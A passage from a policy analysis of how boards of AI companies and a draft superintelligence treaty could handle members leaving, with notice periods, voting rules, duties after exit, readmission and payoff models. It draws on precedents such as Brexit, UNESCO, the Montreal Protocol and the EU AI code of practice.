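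Scher and colleagues say the certification and removal of chips go beyond anything they readily found in earlier withdrawal clauses. They want high barriers to leaving because one state that left to build superintelligence could prompt others to follow. They also list harsher options they left out, such as switches that would let the United States and China permanently disable each other's chips.

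| | Finke | Scher and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | 4 months | 12 months |
| Main purpose of the notice | Free members before an outsider overtakes them | Give time to remove the leaver's capability |
| Response to an outsider that catches up | Members may leave and compete | Members act to stop the outsider |
| What the leaver keeps | Its chips and data centres | No large chip clusters |
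| What the plan depends on | Reputation | Inspection and the threat of force |

The two periods follow from different views of what members should do about an outsider. Under a 12-month rule, a member that gave notice when the outsider began a four-month construction project could not start training until eight months after the outsider did. That is longer than the current American lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months. The delay would be unacceptable in Finke's scenario, but Scher and colleagues would not let the outsider train the model at all.

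### A new model trained during the notice period

Suppose a member wants to leave so that it can train a model above the limit. If it obeys the rules until it leaves, how soon it can start training depends on whether it already has a suitable data centre.

| Member's data centre | Start with no notice | Start with 4 months' notice | Start with 12 months' notice, if it keeps its chips |
|---|---|---|---|
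| Ready now | Immediately | Month 4 | Month 12 |
| Ready after 4 months' construction | Month 4 | Month 4 | Month 12 |
| Ready after 12 months' construction | Month 12 | Month 12 | Month 12 |

Four months' notice delays a member that already has the data centre it needs, but does not delay one that must build it, because that member can build during the notice period. If training takes three months, either member could have its model in month 7, and the others would have had seven months' warning.

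A member that breaks the rules could be much faster. If it owned a data centre and secretly began a three-month run on the day it gave notice, it would finish before even a four-month notice period ended. Extending the period to 12 months would help only if somebody could detect the run. Finke's scenario relies on the member's concern for its reputation, which is weakest once the member has decided to leave.

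The inspectors in the draft superintelligence treaty would have a good chance of detecting such a run, because they would already be monitoring the large data centres. But the departing country could expel them, as North Korea expelled nuclear inspectors shortly before its announcement in 2003. The other members would then have early warning and a legal basis for acting, and would have to decide whether to use force. They might do so against a small country with one data centre, but it is hard to believe they would bomb data centres in the United States or China, both of which have nuclear weapons.

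Removing chips would also leave the country's researchers and their knowledge in place. If better methods later made it possible to train a dangerous model on fewer chips, a certificate issued at exit would be out of date.

A board of companies has no inspectors with treaty powers and no right to take a member's chips. Suppose SAFA required members to submit new models for outside testing. A laboratory could give notice, train a model during the notice period, and release it untested the day after it left. Lengthening the notice period would only postpone the release. It would be better to apply the testing duty to any model whose training began before the exit date, even if the laboratory released it later.

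### Votes during the notice period

Under Article 50 of the EU Treaty, which governed Brexit, a departing country negotiates its exit with the other members but takes no part when they discuss or vote on it among themselves. It keeps its vote on all other matters. The exit agreement needs the votes of at least 72% of the remaining countries, representing at least 65% of their population, so the departing country's absence does not count as a no.

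Britain gave notice on 29 March 2017 that it would leave the EU. The EU treaties would have stopped applying to it after two years, with or without an agreement, but Britain and the other member states extended the deadline three times. Britain left 34 months after giving notice.

While Britain was waiting to leave the EU, it could still vote on plans that would affect only the countries that stayed. In April 2019 the Conservative MP Jacob Rees-Mogg suggested that, if a long extension kept Britain in, it should be as difficult as possible and veto any increase in the EU budget. The government did not take his advice. From that September its officials attended only the EU meetings that it considered important to Britain.

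A departing AI developer could do similar damage by voting for an expensive testing standard that would start after it left and apply only to its competitors. It should therefore lose its vote on rules that start after it leaves, on its own exit terms and on who takes its seat. But it should keep its vote on rules that will apply to it before it leaves, because otherwise the other members could impose a costly new duty on it for its last few months. When the board excludes the departing member from a decision, it should also leave that member out of the total used to calculate the required majority.

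The draft superintelligence treaty's exit article does not suspend a departing Council member's vote, even though a special inspection of a suspected site needs the agreement of the whole Council. If China gave notice, it could veto an inspection of its own data centres during the 12-month notice period, when the other members would most want one.

### Duties that continue after the exit

Under Article 70 of the Vienna Convention, a state that leaves a treaty is freed from future duties but must still meet those it incurred before its exit took effect. All its duties continue in full during the notice period. Helfer observes that these rules stop a state from using exit to escape responsibility for past violations. After Trinidad and Tobago left the American Convention on Human Rights, the Inter-American Commission could still hear complaints about what the country had done as a member.

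Drafters can extend duties much further. The Energy Charter Treaty, which protects foreign investments in energy, continues to apply to existing investments for 20 years after a country leaves. Italy left in 2016, and an oil company began a case against it under the treaty the following year. The testing duty suggested above would likewise continue to apply to existing models. Twenty years would be far too long for a model that may be obsolete in two, so the duty could end when the developer withdraws the model from use.

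Some treaties delay an exit during a crisis. A country that tries to leave the Geneva Conventions during a war remains a party until peace returns. Similarly, a company might give notice that it is leaving an AI board while the board is investigating a serious incident at the company's laboratory. If the company had to remain a full member until the investigation ended, a slow investigation could delay its exit for a long time. The board should therefore require only that the company cooperate until the investigation ends or a set period, perhaps a year, has passed.

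A company that has left may ignore these duties. The board could sue it for breach of contract, though a judgment might come long after the model's release. A deposit would give companies a stronger reason to comply. Each member would pay it on joining, and the board would refund it after the last test.

### The case against strict exit terms

Strict exit terms may discourage parties from joining. Helfer compares an exit clause to an insurance policy. Governments sign treaties without knowing how circumstances will change or how the other parties will behave, and they are more willing to sign if they can get out of a bad bargain. The option to leave may also lead them to accept deeper commitments, and it gives them less reason to stay and cheat.

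AI developers would have good reason to want this insurance. Meta is unlikely to join a board that could decide how it releases its models for years after it left. A board with mild terms might achieve more with Meta as a member than a strict board would without it.

By contrast, *International Agreements, Economic Sovereignty and Exit* (2018) models countries that cooperate without knowing what policies they will want at home in future, and whose level of cooperation affects how likely one of them is to leave. It finds that the possibility of exit makes it best to begin with less cooperation. This does not quite contradict Helfer, who compares a treaty that has an exit clause with one that cautious states might never sign, while the paper compares cooperation that may break down with cooperation that is sure to last. Helfer also accepts that when exit is easy, members that expect others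 to leave have less reason to invest in complying.

Notice periods are one way to let states leave while protecting those that stay. *How withdrawal provisions affect multilateral environmental agreement* (2020) sets out the theory that a right to leave encourages states to join, and that a long notice period reassures them that others will not suddenly take advantage of them. *The Continent of International Law* (2016), by Barbara Koremenos, argues that details such as notice periods keep exit clauses from disrupting cooperation.

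Even after a long notice period, a member that leaves an AI board can take with it capabilities it gained from membership. It may have seen other laboratories' incident reports, including descriptions of attacks that worked, or learned how the board's tests detect dangerous behaviour. Similarly, a state can acquire civil nuclear technology as a member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and later use it for weapons. In 2009 the UN Security Council encouraged exporting countries to make buyers agree that, if they left their inspection agreements, inspections of the supplied equipment would continue and the supplier could demand it back.

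A board can restrict what a departing member takes with it without making it hard to leave. A developer that left would keep its own models, chips and staff, return or delete other members' confidential material, and finish any tests it had committed to. A company joining in good faith loses little by accepting these terms, so they should deter fewer from joining than a long notice period or a fine would. Staff will still remember what they have read, so the board should share its most sensitive material only with those who need it and give newcomers access gradually.

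### How Indonesia and the United States came back

Indonesia left the United Nations in January 1965 to protest Malaysia's seat on the Security Council. The UN Charter has no exit clause, so it was unclear whether Indonesia could leave, but the UN removed the country's flag and nameplate. In September 1966, after General Suharto had taken power, Indonesia announced that it would resume cooperation. The president of the General Assembly treated the absence as a pause in cooperation, no member objected, and Indonesia took its seat again.

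This interpretation spared Indonesia a new application for membership, which any permanent member of the Security Council could have vetoed. But Helfer notes that states that returned to international organisations in this way paid part of the dues for their time away.

The United States left UNESCO, the UN's education, science and culture agency, by formal notice at the end of 1984 and rejoined in 2003. In 2011 it stopped paying its dues because UNESCO had admitted Palestine and American law banned funding an agency that did so. UNESCO members lose their vote in the agency's General Conference when they owe more than the current and previous year's dues combined, and the United States lost its vote in 2013. It remained a member without that vote for five more years while its debt grew, then left again by formal notice at the end of 2018.

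Under UNESCO's constitution, a member still owes such debts after it leaves. The United States asked to return in 2023 and offered to pay its arrears of about $619 million in instalments. The members accepted by 132 votes to 10, and it rejoined in July. By November it had won a seat on the executive board, long before it could have cleared the debt. In July 2025 it announced a third departure, due to take effect on 31 December 2026. Exits from UNESCO take effect at the end of the year after the notice, so the notice period ranges from nearly two years for a member that announces its exit in January to a little over 12 months for one that does so in December.

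Both returns were easy, though for different reasons. The UN could avoid a difficult legal question by treating Indonesia as if it had never left. UNESCO needed American money and accepted a promise of gradual payment. A smaller country with the same debt might have had to pay more of it before returning.

An AI board could copy the instalments, but it should not leave a member's status unclear, as Indonesia's was for about 20 months. In that time, a developer could release several models while the board argued over whether its testing rules applied.

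A returning developer should also have to account for its time away, which neither the UN nor UNESCO needed to ask of a returning state. Before it votes again, it should report any serious incidents that occurred during its absence and submit its current models for testing. If it does both, it should be readmitted automatically, because its competitors could otherwise keep it out. A waiting period before it can vote would discourage it from leaving whenever it disliked a rule and returning for the next important decision.

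### A specimen clause

This clause for a board of AI companies requires a member to give six months' notice before leaving, which gives the board time to test the departing member's latest models and choose a successor. The other members can shorten the period if an outsider is about to overtake everyone, as in Finke's scenario.

1. A member may leave by written notice to all other members. The notice must give its reasons, including any safety concern. The exit is valid whether or not the others accept those reasons.
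2. Membership ends six months after the board receives the notice. The other members may shorten this period by a two-thirds vote.
3. The member may cancel its notice before it takes effect, but may not pause it. Any later notice runs for the full six months. A member that has cancelled one notice needs the others' consent to cancel another within two years.
4. Until it leaves, the member keeps its duties and its vote. It may not vote on its exit terms, its successor or rules that start after it leaves. On these matters the board counts only the other members.
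5. The member must submit for testing every model whose training it began before leaving, whenever it releases the model. This duty ends if it withdraws the model from use.
6. Before leaving, the member must pay what it owes, report all serious incidents, and return or delete other members' confidential material. It must cooperate with any open investigation for up to 12 months after leaving. The board refunds its deposit once it has met its duties under this clause.
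7. A former member may rejoin without a vote once it has agreed a schedule for any debts, reported serious incidents during its absence and submitted its current models for testing. After six months it may stand for the next vacant voting seat.

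## Working out whether leaving pays

A company considering leaving a board compares the burdens of membership with those it would still face after leaving. The comparison depends on seat rules and exit terms, and also on whether the board's rules still affect companies that have left, which the board may not control.

The comparison needs five quantities. The values below are illustrative, in any unit of money.

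| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| *c* | Compliance cost, which the member pays to follow the board's rules | 100 |
| *B* | Membership benefit, such as shared incident data or recognised test results | 40 |
| *F* | Exit penalty, such as a lost deposit | 10 |
| *r* | Reach, the share of a rule's cost that falls on a party even when it is not a member | Varies |
| *c′* | What the rules would cost in full if the board made them without this company | 100 or 130 |

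A member that stays pays *c* and receives *B*, so staying costs it 60. A member that leaves pays *F* plus *r* × *c′*. Leaving therefore gains it nothing if:

*B* + *F* + *r* × *c′* ≥ *c*

D is the developer with 15 votes on the five-member board described earlier. If D leaves, the outside audit passes if the board shares D's votes pro rata, but not if it freezes them. If the audit would cost D 30, *c′* is 130 with pro rata sharing and stays at 100 with frozen votes.

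| Reach | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving if D's votes are frozen | Cost of leaving if others get D's votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 60 | 10 | 10 |
| 25% | 60 | 35 | 42.5 |
| 40% | 60 | 50 | 62 |
| 50% | 60 | 60 | 75 |

With frozen votes, reach must be at least 50% to keep D in. With reassignment, about 38% is enough (50 divided by 130), so the choice of seat rule changes D's decision only when reach is between those two figures. At zero reach, reassignment does not deter D from leaving, because D would no longer have to follow the body's rules, however burdensome they became.

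An outsider has less reason to join than a member has to stay, because it has no deposit to lose by staying out. With the same numbers and *c′* at 130, joining pays only if reach is at least 46%. At 40%, a board could keep D but could not attract a similar company from outside. A larger exit penalty would give D more reason to stay, but it would also make newcomers more cautious about joining.

### What the test leaves out

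The test does not account for the effect of leaving on reputation. A laboratory that leaves a safety board may lose customers who value safety, or gain customers who are tired of restrictions.

It also assumes that D knows how far the rules will reach. In practice D might leave, wait to see whether customers insist on the board's standards, and return if they do. Easy readmission therefore makes leaving less risky, which is a drawback of the automatic return suggested earlier.

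The calculation also leaves out the danger that the rules are meant to reduce. If D's exit makes a serious AI accident more likely, D will bear part of the harm. If D values its own part at 15, the reach needed to keep it in falls from 38% to 27%. But most of the harm would fall on other people, and D has no financial reason to count that.

Finally, the test treats the other members' behaviour as fixed, apart from the new rule. They might relax their own precautions after D leaves, or leave as well.

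### A boycott that lasts six months

A member that boycotts a board expects to come back, so it compares a temporary loss with the chance of a concession. Suppose it loses information and influence worth 3 a month while it stays away, and the concession it wants is worth 60. It keeps following the rules in the meantime.

A six-month boycott causes a loss of 18 and the concession is worth 60, so the boycott is worthwhile only if the chance of winning the concession is above 30%. The expected gain is 12 at a 20% chance and 24 at a 40% chance.

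Once a boycott has begun, the months already lost don't affect whether it is worth continuing. If the member still sees a 20% chance that the board will give in during the next month, it loses 3 by waiting and has an expected gain of 12. A boycott that was a bad idea at the start can therefore continue for a long time.

The other members have to consider future boycotts as well as the present one. If one concession convinces every member that a boycott has a 40% chance of success rather than 20%, similar boycotts become worthwhile for all of them.

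### Why self-enforcing groups are often small

The economist Scott Barrett developed a theory of agreements that no court or police force can impose. He called them self-enforcing because members join and stay only if it serves their interests. His two mathematical models in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) both suggested that such agreements often achieve little.

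In this theory, members stay because the others would respond to an exit in a way that hurts the leaver. *Self-enforcing regional vaccination agreements* explains that members of a group that is cutting pollution cut more when another country joins and less when one leaves. Cutting less punishes both the leaver and the remaining members. A group is internally stable if no member gains by leaving.

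An example with ten identical AI developers shows why stable groups can be small. Each unit of safety work by any developer is worth 1 to each of the ten, because a disaster at one laboratory would bring lawsuits and lost customers to the rest. Doing *q* units costs a developer *q*²/2, so each further unit costs more than the last. A developer acting alone does one unit. A group that maximises its members' joint benefit counts what each unit is worth to every member, so each member does three units in a group of three and ten units in a group of ten.

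A developer that leaves the group goes back to one unit, and each remaining member does one unit less than before.

| Group size before the exit | Cost the leaver saves | Benefit the leaver loses | Does leaving pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.5 | 2 | No |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | No (a tie) |
| 4 | 7.5 | 6 | Yes |
| 10 | 49.5 | 18 | Yes |

In the group of four, the leaver does three units less and the three others do one unit less each. The leaver loses 6 in benefits but saves 7.5 in costs. As the group grows, each member must do more work, and the cost saved by leaving grows faster than the benefit lost. The largest stable group has three members. FAO's *International environmental agreements reconsidered* also reports a version of the theory in which the self-enforcing agreement has three countries.

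If all ten developers cooperated, each would gain 50. With a group of three, each member gains 11.5 and each of the seven outsiders gains 15.5. All ten miss most of the possible gain, and the outsiders do better than the members whose work they benefit from.

Three companies are also planning SAFA, but the matching number is a coincidence and doesn't show that SAFA would be stable. Real developers differ in size and can't measure safety work in equal units. The example does show that a board can lose members even when everyone would gain from full cooperation, and that more demanding rules make leaving more tempting.

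Barrett similarly concludes in *International Cooperation and the International Commons* that cooperation is often hardest when it would bring the largest gains, because deterring free riders then requires severe penalties that members may be unwilling to impose. One alternative is to require less of each member so that more of them stay. The White House Accord, which has six companies and no binding duties, resembles this option.

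### Penalties that members would really impose

The same article links leaving a treaty to breaking its rules. A country can escape a treaty's penalties for breaking the rules by giving notice and leaving. If the other parties can deter it from leaving, they can also deter it from breaking the rules, because the worst breach it has reason to commit is to act as a non-member would. Before an AI board fines members for skipping tests, it should check whether they could avoid the fine by resigning.

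A penalty also needs someone willing to carry it out. *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) describes how a country could escape the penalty in the Kyoto Protocol. A country that emitted 100 tonnes too much had to cut an extra 130 tonnes in the next period. But the limit for that period needed the country's consent, so it could demand a looser one and cancel the penalty.

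In the other case, the United States imposed tariffs on steel in 2002 and the World Trade Organization ruled against them. The European Union prepared its own tariffs on products such as Florida citrus. President Bush lifted the steel tariffs before the European ones took effect. The threat worked because the EU could carry it out without American consent.

A deposit passes this test because the board already holds the money. Cutting a former member off from all safety information might fail it, because withholding some warnings would endanger everyone. If the board learned of an attack that makes models help users build weapons, it would probably warn the former member anyway, and the company would know this before it left. It is better to share urgent warnings with all developers and reserve other benefits, such as detailed test methods or cheaper audits, for members.

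### Agreements that end if too many members leave

Under a minimum-participation clause, an agreement takes effect, or stays in effect, only while it has a certain number of members. Suppose the ten developers adopt a clause that ends the agreement if anyone leaves. Without the clause, a developer that left would see its gain rise from 50 to 81.5, because the other nine would keep working hard. With it, leaving would no longer pay, because all ten would return to acting alone and the developer's gain would fall to 9.5.

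The other nine may not want to apply the clause, because they would each gain 41.5 by continuing without the leaver and only 9.5 by giving up. A developer that expects them to keep going will leave anyway. Barrett raises this problem for treaties in general, since parties can renegotiate and often do.

Some treaties between governments have such clauses. FAO cites a plant-protection agreement for Southeast Asia and the Pacific, signed by 22 countries, which ends automatically if its membership falls too low. It also suggests that a harsher clause might not have been credible in a similar agreement on desert locusts.

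A clause that only delays the start of an agreement is easier to believe, because nobody has to abandon a working arrangement to apply it. It also protects the first members from bearing the burden alone. But it does not stop members from leaving later, and it may not persuade them to join in the first place. The Kyoto Protocol's obligations took effect only after enough countries had ratified it, and Barrett judges that this did little to change their behaviour.

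On an AI board, the clause would suit rules that are useless unless nearly everyone takes part, such as a joint pause in training. Incident reporting helps even with three members, so a threat to stop it would be hard to believe and harmful if carried out.

### The Montreal Protocol's trade ban

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best-known agreement to have overcome these problems. It phases out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Its members agreed to ban trade with non-members in those chemicals and in products that contain them.

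Barrett considers the trade ban the main reason for countries to join and comply. He reports that, as of 2008, members had never had to impose it. The threat was credible because members had their own reasons to carry it out. If only some countries stopped making CFCs, production would move to the others, undoing the members' efforts and harming their industries. A trade ban would have prevented this leakage.

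According to Brack, negotiators later disagreed about the ban's main purpose. Some saw it as a way to gain members, while others thought it was meant mainly to stop industry from moving and that higher membership was a side effect. Brack also says that non-members were exempt if they followed the Protocol's limits and submitted data to prove it.

Richer countries also paid poorer ones to take part in the Protocol. By July 2007, they had contributed $2.27 billion to a fund that covered the costs of compliance. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* gives India as an example. India had planned to expand its CFC production, but joined in 1992 after its potential export market shrank and it was promised payments. It is hard to tell which mattered more.

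A trade ban also makes joining more attractive as membership grows, because outsiders lose access to a larger market. Barrett compares this to a coordination game, in which each country wants to do what most others do. But if several large members left, the members-only market would shrink, and the remaining members would have less reason to stay. This could start a chain exit, in which each departure makes the next more likely.

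Conditions for the Montreal Protocol were unusually favourable. Substitutes for CFCs were fairly cheap, and the companies that made CFCs were well placed to sell them. The ban also applied to goods that customs officers could inspect. Members never extended it to goods made using CFCs but not containing them, because experts found that this was not feasible.

AI models cross borders over the internet, and anyone can copy an open model. A board of developers also cannot close a market by itself. Its closest equivalent to the trade ban would be for banks, hospitals and cloud companies to buy only models that had passed its tests. They would be more likely to do this if buying an untested model exposed them to lawsuits.

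### Why brokers and nuclear operators stay in

FINRA, which SAFA is modeled on, gets most of its power over members from a US law that requires nearly every firm trading securities with the public to join. The main exception is for firms that trade only on an exchange they belong to. A broker that dislikes FINRA's rules can leave, but it would have to give up most of its business.

Membership was voluntary when FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, began in 1939. To encourage firms to join, it let members give each other trade discounts that its rules barred them from giving to outsiders. From the 1960s, brokers could stay out if they accepted direct supervision by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator. Congress removed that choice in 1983.

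SAFA would have neither the law nor the regulator behind it. Stan reports that the companies first wanted a body with federal oversight. Without a law, SAFA would look more like the voluntary association of 1939, and it would need a benefit as valuable as those discounts.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) shows how an industry can create one. US nuclear operators set it up in 1979, after the accident at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. Every company that runs a commercial US nuclear plant belongs to it. Teams that include staff from other companies inspect each plant about every two years and give it a grade, which is confidential but known to the other companies' chief executives.

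The operators own a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers INPO's grades when setting premiums. A company that left INPO could therefore lose its insurance. Federal rules require operators to carry property insurance, so the company could then have trouble keeping its licence.

Federal law also makes every operator contribute when the damage from an accident exceeds the plant's own liability insurance, with a cap of more than $150 million per reactor. Each company therefore has a direct reason to worry about a badly run plant elsewhere. In the payoff test, the leaver's own costs now include the danger that was missing from them.

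AI companies have no such pool, though they could create one. If a board's members insured each other against claims for serious harm, they would have reason to inspect each other closely, and a company that left would have to find cover elsewhere. It could probably do so if ordinary insurers offered similar terms. INPO also has advantages that an AI board lacks, since a nuclear plant cannot move abroad and a federal regulator can shut it down.

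### What refusing the EU code has cost Meta and xAI

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI models is the closest example from the AI field. Its signatories have no binding votes, so it provides little evidence about seats, but it shows what happens when a company refuses to join a scheme whose underlying rules apply to it anyway.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI explains how developers can meet their duties under the AI Act, which apply whether or not they sign the code. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that have signed in full, including Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, but not Meta. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, as The Standard's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* reported, so it must show in other ways that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright.

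Euronews' *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* (2025) quotes Meta's Joel Kaplan, who feared that "over-reach" would hold back the development of advanced models in Europe. Meta also complained of legal uncertainty and of measures that went beyond the AI Act.

On paper, refusing to sign is a disadvantage. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), companies outside the code must report what they do to comply and explain why it is enough, for instance by comparing their measures with the code's. They may also receive more requests for information and for access to their models. Bertuzzi (2025) wrote in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* that signatories could expect less scrutiny and smaller fines.

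The EU has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. The Commission's AI Office can demand documents, evaluate models, order corrections and impose fines, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). Under the AI Act, a fine on a developer of general-purpose models can reach 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. PPC Land's *Meta faces 3% turnover fines in 5 days* (2026) gives Meta's revenue for the first quarter of 2026 as $56.31 billion. If Meta's revenue stayed at that level for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $6.8 billion.

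By the end of November, the Commission had announced no fine or formal case against Meta or xAI under these rules. On 29 August the AI Office sent its first binding requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One set concerned safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published the required summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. The Commission has not named the recipients, so it is not known whether Meta or xAI is among them.

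Signing has not spared companies from scrutiny either. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked OpenAI and Anthropic, which have both signed the code, for more details of their recent safety incidents. The Commission seems to have chosen them because of the incidents, regardless of whether they had signed.

Meta has also kept its access to the European market. Κωστάκη (2026) reports in *Έτοιμη να αποδεχθεί τις δεσμεύσεις της Meta η Κομισιόν* that the Commission confirmed on 30 November that Meta had told it about the coming release of its Muse agent in the EU. Meta and X, xAI's sister company, have both faced EU investigations in 2026, but under a separate law on online platforms, so those cases are not a consequence of refusing the code.

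The clearest benefit Meta misses is a place in the Signatory Taskforce, a group of signatories that the AI Office chairs. Members discuss how to apply the code, may comment on draft guidance and hear what the regulator expects (BABL AI's *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance*). At the fourth meeting, for example, the AI Office went through what developers must tell copyright holders about the programs that collect training data from websites (CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations*).

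The Taskforce is for signatories, so Meta presumably has no place in it, though no one has reported that Meta asked to attend and was turned away. xAI's position is less clear because it signed one chapter. The Taskforce's published rules include a list of members, which would settle the question. A company left out may lose little, because the Taskforce need meet only once a year and the AI Office also holds public consultations on its guidance.

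In the payoff test, the code has high reach because of the Act, but it offers modest benefits. Suppose following the code would cost a company 100 and meeting the Act's duties in its own way would cost 80. Signatories can withdraw at any time without penalty, so *F* is zero. Signing then pays only if its benefits are worth at least 20. Simpler paperwork and a yearly meeting may be worth more than that to a small developer but less to a company with Meta's legal department.

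Meta signs when the terms suit it. In July 2026 it joined a different EU code, on labelling AI-generated content, five days before the legal duties it covers took effect. PPC Land points out that this was consistent with Meta's earlier refusal, since the two codes cover different duties. Four months of enforcement is also too short to judge whether staying out pays. A large fine on a company outside the code, or a visibly lighter one on a signatory, would change the calculation for everyone.

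### Antitrust limits on penalising outsiders

A board of competitors that punishes outsiders may break competition law. In the United States, the main risk is that a court will treat the penalty as a group boycott, an agreement among companies to cut off a rival.

In *Radiant Burners* (1961), a manufacturer claimed that a gas-industry association had unfairly refused to approve its burner, and that gas companies in the association then refused to supply gas for it. The Supreme Court allowed the lawsuit to proceed. An AI board would face a similar claim if its members refused to supply computing power to a developer whose model the board had not certified.

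In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the Court found that the exchange broke antitrust law by ordering its members to cut their direct telephone lines to a non-member broker without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The exchange was liable even though a federal statute gave it the power to regulate its members. A board without such a statute would have even more reason to give notice, explain its decisions and allow appeals.

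The Court was more lenient in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985), where a buying cooperative had expelled a member. It held that expulsion is not automatically illegal unless the group has market power or controls something that rivals need in order to compete. A safety certificate that every large customer demanded might well qualify, so a more effective penalty would also carry more legal risk for the board.

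Voting can create liability too. In *Allied Tube* (1988), makers of steel pipes for electrical wiring recruited 230 people to join the association that wrote an influential safety code and vote to keep plastic pipes out of it. The association rejected plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. The US Supreme Court held that the steel companies were not immune from an antitrust claim. Developers that used a departed rival's votes to pass a standard only they could meet would risk the same claim.

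EU competition guidelines offer a safe harbour to standards bodies that are open to all competitors, work transparently, give everyone fair access to the standard and do not oblige anyone to follow it. An AI board that made its standard compulsory would lose that safe harbour, though its arrangement might still be lawful.

Government supervision reduces these risks. FINRA operates under a statute, and the SEC approves its rules and hears appeals. Even so, a federal appeals court ruled in 2024, at a preliminary stage, that FINRA could not expel the brokerage Alpine Securities until the SEC had a chance to review the decision. SAFA would have no such supervision, so its founders should not assume they could penalise Meta for staying out.

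### Keeping the standard open to small developers

Standards can also keep out new competitors without any penalty. If a required test costs $5 million, that is 0.05% of yearly revenue for a developer that earns $10 billion and 5% for one that earns $100 million.

Aidan Gomez of Cohere, who made the "cartel" charge, accepts that AI needs guardrails, according to The Straits Times. He objects to rules written by his largest competitors, but his company has signed the EU code, which independent experts drafted.

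The Montreal Protocol dealt with a similar complaint from poorer countries by giving them easier limits at first and paying their compliance costs. Barrett argues that such payments helped make the threat of sanctions fair. An AI board could likewise charge small developers less for testing and give them longer to meet a new standard, while requiring the same level of safety from any model capable enough to be dangerous.

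The Protocol's exemption for outsiders that followed its limits is also worth copying. Customers would then ask whether a model had passed the tests, regardless of whether its developer belonged to the board. An independent laboratory should run the tests so that outsiders do not have to hand their models to competitors. The exemption would be easier to defend in court than a penalty for staying out and would protect the public just as well.

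The exemption would remove one reason to join, since outsiders could sell their models without paying dues. But a company that left would still have to meet nearly all of the board's standards, including any its rivals adopted after it had gone. With the numbers used at the start and a reach of 90%, leaving would cost D 127 if others received its votes and 100 if the board froze them. Staying would cost 60, so the board could freeze D's votes and still keep D.

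## What past withdrawals show

The payoff test shows when leaving would be worthwhile, but members can misjudge the consequences or threaten to leave without meaning it. Governments have left international organisations often enough for researchers to look for patterns. Companies have a shorter record of leaving voluntary bodies, but in 2025 an alliance of banks lost so many members that it closed.

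### Which states leave

*Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) counts 387 withdrawals between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. The two political scientists found them mainly by searching news reports, because organisations do not report exits to any common register. They included only bodies with a founding treaty, at least three member states, a secretariat and regular meetings. SAFA, the Frontier Model Forum and the White House Accord would not meet that definition, so the findings apply to AI companies only by analogy.

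Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's first statistical study, published in 2019, covered about 200 withdrawals since 1945. States were more likely to leave when their policy preferences had moved away from those of the other members, and when a powerful member had already left. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (2024), they note that levels of democracy also mattered but nationalism did not, at least between 1975 and 2014. Choi (2022) found that nationalism did have an effect, so this result is open to dispute.

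Their later work adds that states losing power relative to others are more likely to leave. A declining state will have less bargaining power in a few years, so it has reason to force a decision now, while a rising state does better to wait.

Researchers disagree about whether members are more likely to leave organisations with greater authority. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found no such link, but Daßler and Heinkelmann-Wild (2021) found that these organisations had more withdrawals. Even a clear answer would be hard to apply to a new AI board, because states that dislike strong organisations may never join them.

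Many states come back. The 2024 study puts the share that rejoin at 40%, and the 2026 count puts it at about half.

### What leaving costs

When a state leaves an international organization, the losses are mostly to its reputation. *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025) found that analysts rated countries as politically riskier after an exit and that investors had less confidence in them. Other states also became less likely to sign treaties with them or elect them to a temporary seat on the UN Security Council.

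Material losses were small on average. The researchers had expected this, partly because states leave when doing so will not hurt them much and can often replace what the organisation provided. The average is therefore a poor guide to what a typical member would lose, since the members with the most to lose have usually stayed.

An AI developer can't win a Security Council seat, so if it left a safety board, it would be more likely to see the damage in its insurance premiums, its sales to cautious customers such as hospitals, or its rivals' willingness to join projects with it. These losses would add to the exit penalty in the payoff test.

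### When an exit ends the organisation

The 2024 study followed 532 organisations from 1909 to 2014, of which 136 died. An organisation counted as dead if it fell below three members, held no full meeting for ten years or dissolved its secretariat. On average, a withdrawal did not measurably raise the risk of death, and neither did several withdrawals in the same year.

Founding members were the exception. The study's estimate implies that an organisation was about five times as likely to die in the year after a founder announced its withdrawal. Few organisations died after losing any member, so the estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 20 times. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that a founder's exit weakens an organisation's leadership and legitimacy.

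Organisations that lost an economically powerful member tended to survive. In some cases the exit prompted reforms, and in others the remaining members found it easier to agree. The size of the effect on survival is unclear because the estimate is extreme, probably because no organisation in the data ceased to exist in the year after such an exit.

If SAFA's three founders were its only members, any member that left would be both a founder and powerful, and the two findings would point in opposite directions. The study also leaves out two organisations that had five or fewer members and dissolved after recent withdrawals, because an exit from such a small body is almost the same as its death. SAFA might be a body of this kind.

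### Threats that come to nothing

States carry out only about 10% of their threats to leave, according to some calculations that von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite. But a board would be wrong to treat the other 90% as bluffs.

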